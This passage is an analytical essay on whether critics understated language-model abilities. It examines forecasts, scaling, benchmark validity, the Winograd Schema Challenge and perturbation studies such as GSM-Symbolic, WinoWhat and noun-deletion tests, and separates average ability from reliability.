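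Alexander and Marcus mostly agreed on the facts. Alexander also printed a failure, on a long prompt about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. GPT-4o could handle a few relations at once but lost track of longer lists. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember instructions heard once. Marcus attributed it to limits inherent in large language models and predicted that counterexamples would still be "easy to find at the end of 2027". That prediction has a year left to run. It has no judge and no definition of "easy", although Marcus mentioned finding half a dozen counterexamples in under an hour, which could serve as a standard.

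His other forecast for the end of 2027 is much better specified. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed ten tasks and agreed to let a panel decide whether AI could do eight of them. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if it can't, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can. At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to come out ahead. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three others call for Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. Even if AI did the other seven tasks, it would still need to do one of these three, so Marcus could win the bet even if AI systems far exceed anything he expected in 2020.

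In an early snapshot of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the crowd forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The blog Planned Obsolescence noted that by mid-2026 there were reports of AI proving dozens of theorems. This makes the old odds a poor guide to at least the bet's proof and discovery tasks.

### Optimists who missed, and a sceptic who half revised

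Enthusiasts have also made forecasts that missed. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, a forecast that Fortune (2025) traces to the belief that more computing power is all AI needs. *2025 in AI predictions* rates it mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to score. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could, but the company did not achieve this. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, though forecasts made with 60% confidence should be wrong four times in ten. All three forecasts had short deadlines, and missing one is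 weak evidence about what happens a year or two later.

Those examples come from people who said something memorable. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* page is a more complete record, because the annual report grades every forecast it made the year before. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Some of the misses were too bullish. The 2023 edition predicted that self-improving agents would beat the best results in a complex environment within a year, and that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. The report marked both wrong. A more recent forecast, by a writer for Planned Obsolescence who follows AI closely, was too cautious. In January 2026 the writer forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, and by early March the estimate already looked clearly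 too low.

In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, published in May 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" and complained that OpenAI had mostly shown it matching older systems on standard benchmarks. Gwern recalls that disappointment was the consensus at the time, and that within half a year researchers were explaining how obvious the results had been. In a careful later review, nostalgebraist kept most of the criticisms but withdrew a few. Nostalgebraist now thought it "just wrong" to have called the paper just about the least interesting of its kind, because it was worth knowing what happens at that scale. When writing the original post, nostalgebraist had also not believed that OpenAI seriously meant people to use models by prompting them.

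The forecast came in nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft that sets out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

1. Models will keep getting better at predicting text as developers add data and computing.
2. This could continue until only the true randomness in text is left.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
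4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

Of these, nostalgebraist accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. In this view, scaling mostly made existing strengths more reliable, and GPT-3's size added little that a careful user couldn't find in a much smaller model. Larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would stay weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, and little would come of it.

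The draft was not a simple underclaim, since nostalgebraist argued in it that prompting badly understates what models know and proposed fine-tuning as a fairer test. By November 2021 nostalgebraist had added notes correcting some of the evidence, including preliminary results in which a few abilities appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. The forecast about reasoning still looks poor in hindsight, because AI systems built on language models reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad less than four years later. However, those systems had extensive training in reasoning that GPT-3 never had, and the forecast was about making models larger.

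### Whether scaling did it alone

Many sceptics can make the same defence. In February 2025, when OpenAI released its very large GPT-4.5, Marcus wrote that he had predicted a wall for "pure scaling", meaning more data and more computing, and that the new model proved him right because it still made things up and made stupid errors. Those errors are weak evidence, since a model can improve a good deal and keep some of its faults. But he was right to distinguish the forecast that scaling alone would fail from the forecast that language models would fail. A language model that succeeds with something besides scaling refutes only the second.

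Steinhardt estimated what caused the rise in MATH scores from Minerva in 2022 to the June 2023 record, which a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 set. He guessed that about 11 points came from a larger model, a better balance between size and data, and more training data, and about 8 from fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions. He attributed most of the gain on MMLU to scale, since GPT-4 set that record with five worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning for the test. GPT-4 also reached 84.3% on MATH within weeks with the help of a tool for running code, though one of the dataset's creators objected that students in these math competitions can't use calculators.

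After GPT-4, parameter count stopped being a good guide to progress. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-3, and that the leading models of late 2024 had roughly a tenth as many as GPT-4. Forecasts that ever larger networks would drive progress were wrong about those years. Scaling may still have continued, because developers can train a small model on far more text, and reasoning training also takes a lot of computing. The instruction-tuned GPT-3 is the clearest case of a gain without an increase in size.

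The evidence therefore suggests that scale probably accounted for most of the progress up to GPT-4, and that training methods and tools accounted for a larger share afterwards. Sceptics who doubted only scaling have not been refuted, but their forecast was never really tested, because no laboratory kept its methods fixed while adding computing power. The line on the HellaSwag chart had a similar weakness because it allowed for no improvement in methods, which a reader in 2019 would have had to estimate to predict what models could do by 2023.

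## The reply that the critiques were about measurement

GPT-4's 95.3% on HellaSwag overtook a forecast about benchmark scores, but it didn't settle whether GPT-4 has human-level common sense, because an audit found serious faults in the questions. Defenders of the shortcut studies can say much the same about most of the progress since 2018. On their account, a shortcut study showed that a particular score did not justify a particular claim, without establishing what models can do, and later improvements in models don't change that finding.

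This is a strong reply. A thermometer that reads 39 degrees whatever it touches gives no reason to think a patient has a fever, even if the patient has one. Similarly, a simple classifier could correctly label two thirds of SNLI without seeing the premises, which would be a fault in SNLI even if every later model understood every sentence.

How strongly a score supports a claim of ability depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the score is if the model has the ability than if it lacks it. When shortcuts bring this ratio close to 1, the score is almost no evidence in either direction. A critic who makes the measurement reply can therefore say "we don't know whether the model can do this", but needs further evidence to say that it can't.

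### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Its scores can be perfectly repeatable even if it doesn't. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, apply the idea to machine learning, where it concerns how well a dataset and its scoring represent the task researchers make claims about.

Raji and colleagues mainly criticize benchmarks that researchers present as general, such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos, and GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks. Their paper's title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. He walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a finite dataset can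 no more represent "language understanding" than a museum can hold everything in the world, and that designers pick tasks because they are available, without a theory of the ability they want to test.

SuperGLUE's history supports them on the choice of tasks. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) describe in *SuperGLUE* how they asked other researchers for task proposals and received about 30. They then dropped tasks that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT, along with some that had licensing or format problems. This is a sensible way to find difficult tasks, but it doesn't ensure that the eight remaining tasks cover language understanding.

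The museum argument is weaker against narrower claims. A few hundred well-chosen sums are good evidence that someone can add, even though no test contains every possible sum. A test's validity depends partly on the claim it is used to support, and Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for more limited purposes.

Bowman and Dahl put validity first among their four criteria for a good benchmark, but admit that they know of no simple way to check it. As a partial check, they suggest that a clear improvement on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task on the same kind of text.

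### Sorting the claims

The measurement reply applies only to critics' claims about measurement. Many of these critics also made claims about a model, or about every model of some kind, and those claims need different evidence.

| Source | Claim | What it is about | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | Artifacts skew the mix of examples in SNLI | A test | A mistake in the analysis of SNLI |
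| Niven and Kao | BERT learned nothing about argument comprehension | A tested model | Better tests of the same fine-tuned BERT |
| Marcus and Davis | GPT-3 is not a reliable interpreter of the world | A tested model | Evidence that GPT-3 seldom makes such mistakes |
| Linzen | Current deep learning systems behave unpredictably on unfamiliar material | All systems of the time | Systems of that time that behave predictably |
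| Bender and Koller | No pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" | Every model of a kind, at any date | One pure language model that can |

Results from a model built years later could refute only one of these claims, Bender and Koller's. Niven and Kao's claim was about BERT, so GPT-4's results can't show that it was wrong.

Within a few pages, Gururangan and colleagues made claims about the test, the models they studied, and supervised models in general. They wrote that artifacts make no single example incorrect and are "a problem with the sample distribution", which is a claim only about the test. But they also concluded that the ability of inference models to recognise entailment is "lower than previously perceived", and that the models "rely heavily" on artifacts. In the discussion, they wrote that the evidence strongly suggests supervised models will exploit whatever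 shortcuts a dataset contains.

"Lower than previously perceived" is an estimate of the models' ability, though it could be read charitably as meaning only that people had trusted the scores too much. A faulty test alone would naturally suggest only that their ability is unknown. The estimate rests on the models' weaker results on examples the simple classifier got wrong, which is reasonable evidence about three networks from before BERT. The statement about supervised models in general was too strong, because researchers have since trained models on data with shortcuts that the models did not learn.

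### The Winograd schemas

The Winograd Schema Challenge is the best test of the measurement reply, because its designers included some of the field's leading sceptics and they have written frankly about what happened to it. Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, proposed it in 2010 as a better test of intelligence than the Turing test. It is named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A second version replaces "feared" with "advocated".

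"They" means the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. A reader seems to need some knowledge of councils, permits and protests to tell which. Levesque ruled out pairs with an easier clue. He excluded "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" because pills can't be pregnant, and a pair about a racing car and a school bus because "racecar" and "fast" so often occur together.

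The pairing protects the test against shortcuts. Examiners pick one sentence at random from each pair and ask what the pronoun refers to. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right half the time. Good pairs are hard to write, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour.

At the only Winograd Schema Challenge competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a set of pronoun questions related to the standard set of 273 sentences. By November 2019, a fine-tuned RoBERTa had scored 90.1% on the standard set, and in 2020 GPT-3 scored 88.3% on it without fine-tuning. People had scored 92% on about half of the standard set.

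The SuperGLUE version is the commonsense test Bowman used to contrast BERT, which did slightly worse than chance, with DeBERTa, which scored 96%. "Chance" here means always giving the more common answer, which scores 65.1%. BERT scored 64.3%, about one question fewer out of 146. Pengcheng He and colleagues reported 95.9% for DeBERTa, or 140 of the 146 questions.

BERT's score depended partly on how researchers had set up the task. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), a team that included Bowman, examined this in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, after RoBERTa had raised the record on the SuperGLUE version from 64% to 89%. One of their examples is "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset." The standard method for BERT marked "Jim" and "he" and asked the model whether they referred to the same person, yes or no. RoBERTa's developers instead blanked out the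 pronoun and had the model compare "Jim" with "Kevin" as fillers, which is close to its pretraining task.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models 60 times in each format. Switching from the yes-or-no format to the fill-in-the-blank format raised accuracy on the validation questions by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 for BERT, with no change to either model's pretraining. RoBERTa still beat BERT when both used the fill-in-the-blank format, so part of the improvement was real. But Liu and colleagues saw little other evidence that reasoning had improved as much as the record suggested.

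The jump to 89% exaggerated progress, and the 64.3% score understated BERT's ability. Anyone who cited 64.3% as proof that BERT couldn't resolve pronouns was relying on an invalid measurement, and so was anyone who took 96% as proof of common sense.

### What the designers conceded

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, including Marcus and Leora Morgenstern, concede in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that systems have largely overcome the challenge as Levesque first formulated it. They also concede that they were wrong to assume a system would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models do this very well, they write, "in contrast to our expectations and predictions".

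They deny that the models' success shows commonsense reasoning. They think the challenge met two of its three goals, since people find it easy and examiners can mark it easily, but did not adequately test common sense. Their reasons vary in strength.

One explanation is that some sentences were flawed. Other researchers found that simple word associations solve 37 of the 273. For example, when a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, "it" is probably the roof, because people repair roofs more often than trees. This can't explain much of the models' success, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%.

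*Back to Square One* (2021) gives a better reason, attributing the apparent progress to lax scoring, leftover artifacts, and knowledge that leaked in from large training sets. Scores fell significantly when the researchers corrected for these. But Kocijan and colleagues point out that the study covered models trained for the task, so it doesn't explain why models without that training succeeded. They also report that models which chose the right answer often couldn't recognise the right explanation for it. That is good evidence about the models of the time, but weak evidence about later ones.

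Some people raised the measurement objection long before any system passed the challenge. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without understanding. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether a passing system would really convince them of its intelligence. Neither can fairly be accused of retreating to the objection only after systems passed. But the designers had predicted that a machine would need common sense to pass, and that prediction about capability failed.

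They also now take a more guarded position, writing that there is little evidence that models can do commonsense reasoning "consistently well". A model might reason sensibly nine times in ten and still fall short of that standard, so the word "consistently" changes the question from whether models can reason this way to how reliably they do.

Kocijan and colleagues suggest that a better test might ask a system to read a long document and give free-form answers to open questions, or to carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Chatbots now do both every day. But the paper sets no pass mark, so it's unclear how well a system would have to do for the test's designers to accept that it had common sense.

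### Fresh and altered questions

Researchers can apply Bowman and Dahl's check by altering old questions or writing new ones. If a model has learned the task, its score should stay about the same.

The best-known test of this kind for large language models is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They turned school maths problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Scores differed between versions and fell when the numbers changed. When they added one statement that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer, some models' scores fell by up to 65%. This was good evidence that the original scores overstated how dependable those models were. But many of the models still solved most of the problems in which only the names and numbers had changed, which they couldn't have done by remembering answers.

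In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote each sentence in WinoGrande so that the blank came at the end. WinoGrande is a much larger, crowdsourced successor to the Winograd schemas. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

| Model | Original sentences | Rewritten sentences |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |

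Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande overestimates the models' reasoning, because the models scored lower when its sentences were rewritten to put the blank at the end. They looked for the questions in training data and found that memorisation had little effect. However, the rewriting also changed the scoring. They scored the original sentences by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the words after each name, but scored the rewritten ones by comparing the probabilities of the names themselves. A name may get a higher probability simply because it is more common. Three annotators also agreed that the rewriting was acceptable in only 85 of 100 sampled sentences. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop in scores comes from weak reasoning.

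*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) likewise found that paraphrasing the questions lowered scores on the science test ARC. Two models with about 7 billion parameters answered the questions, and models of this size also wrote the paraphrases, so some errors may come from bad paraphrases.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis avoided several of these problems in November 2026 by using new inference questions in two styles. The 148 questions described earlier avoided the best-known cues. Another 168 imitated MultiNLI, including the habits of its crowd workers. They then deleted every noun and measured how much of each model's above-chance performance survived:

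R = 100 × ( score after deletion − chance ) / ( score before deletion − chance )

On MultiNLI itself, the open model OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3% with the sentences intact. Without nouns, the sentences no longer mentioned who or what they were about, but the model still scored about 72%, keeping 70% of its advantage over guessing. On ANLI, it kept only 19% of its advantage.

The new questions show where this robustness comes from. Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style questions (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes cues such as "not" and "never", all seven models they tested this way kept more of their performance on the cue-free questions. Memorisation can't be the reason, since none of the models had seen the questions.

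So MultiNLI was still a flawed test eight years after Gururangan and colleagues exposed its artifacts, and much more capable models can still use them. Yet with the sentences intact, the same models clearly didn't need these cues, since they got 93% to 98% of the questions without them right, only one to five points less than on the questions with them. The questions were easy, and for most of them a single volunteer who wasn't a native English speaker checked the label, so a harder set might reveal a larger gap.

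A model can also do well on an invalid test without using shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, which asks models to answer from biomedical passages, and removed the passages. The models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, probably because they already knew the answers. BioASQ is therefore a weak test of reading, but the models' medical knowledge is a real ability.

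### Average ability and reliability

Many disagreements about altered questions come from treating a benchmark average as a measure of reliability. Suppose two models each average 90% on 100 questions. Model A always gets the same 90 right and the other 10 wrong. Model B has a 90% chance on every question, every time. Ask each question in k different wordings, and let p be the chance of a right answer to a given question:

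average score = mean of p

share of questions right in every wording = mean of p^k

When each question is asked in five wordings, A is right every time on 90 questions and B on only about 59, assuming that B's errors are independent. But if B answers each question five times and takes a majority vote, it gets about 99% right, while A stays at 90%. B's lower score therefore doesn't show that it understands less. B has an ability that it uses unreliably, whereas A can't answer ten of the questions at all.

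Averages also hide differences between kinds of question, so a model can beat the human average and still do worse than people on some of the skills tested. DeBERTa's average on SuperGLUE was just above the human one, but it missed six of the Winograd questions, on which people scored 100%. It was well ahead of people on a reading test with several correct answers per question.

Establishing reliability also takes far more data than establishing ability. Kocijan and colleagues calculate that 100 schemas are more than enough to distinguish a system that guesses from one that is right 95% of the time. But DeBERTa's six mistakes in 146 questions are compatible with a true error rate from about 1.5% to 9%. To be reasonably sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 questions, a researcher needs it to answer about 3,000 questions without a mistake.

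Kocijan and colleagues are therefore right that high benchmark scores are a poor reason to trust a system with driving, where rare errors can kill. Marcus and Davis were right about GPT-3's reliability for the same reason. A few clear failures are enough to show that a system can't be relied on every time, but they are very weak evidence that it lacks an ability altogether. Critics underclaim when they use such failures to argue that the ability is missing.

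### When the reply comes too late

One way to tell a real criticism of a test from an excuse is to ask what the critic would have concluded if the model had failed. A critic who would have counted failure as evidence against an ability has to count success as at least some evidence for it.

Failing a test can change the probability that a system has common sense much more than passing does. Suppose that probability starts at 50%, and that the system would pass 95% of the time if it had common sense and 60% of the time, through shortcuts, if it didn't. Passing raises the probability to 61%, and failing lowers it to 11%. A critic can consistently say that such a test is good at detecting a lack of common sense and that passing it is only weak evidence of common sense, but not that passing is no evidence at all.

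Gururangan and colleagues' analysis of SNLI passes this check easily, because it would have held whatever any network scored. The Winograd designers pass it in part. They had said that any score clearly above 50% would be a significant step towards understanding, but now say the models' success isn't necessarily progress towards common sense. Marcus does worse, because he counted GPT-2's wrong answers as evidence against learning from text but gave little weight to later right answers.

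People who make the underclaiming argument accept most of the measurement reply's points about tests. Bowman, who helped create SNLI, MultiNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and Dahl open their 2021 paper by declaring evaluation broken for many language tasks. They add that systems with near-perfect scores "have not achieved human-level competence at their tasks". Bowman blames poor evaluation for some of the underclaiming, and cites Raji and colleagues' museum paper for the point that better benchmarks may not be enough. DeBERTa's developers also wrote that their model was "by no means" at human level, though they called its SuperGLUE result a milestone towards general AI.

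These concessions are also awkward for Bowman. To show that a critic has understated a model's abilities, he needs a valid way to measure them. His comparison of BERT with DeBERTa relied on a test whose results, his own team had found, depend heavily on format. His case would have been stronger if he had compared the two models in the same format on newly written sentences.
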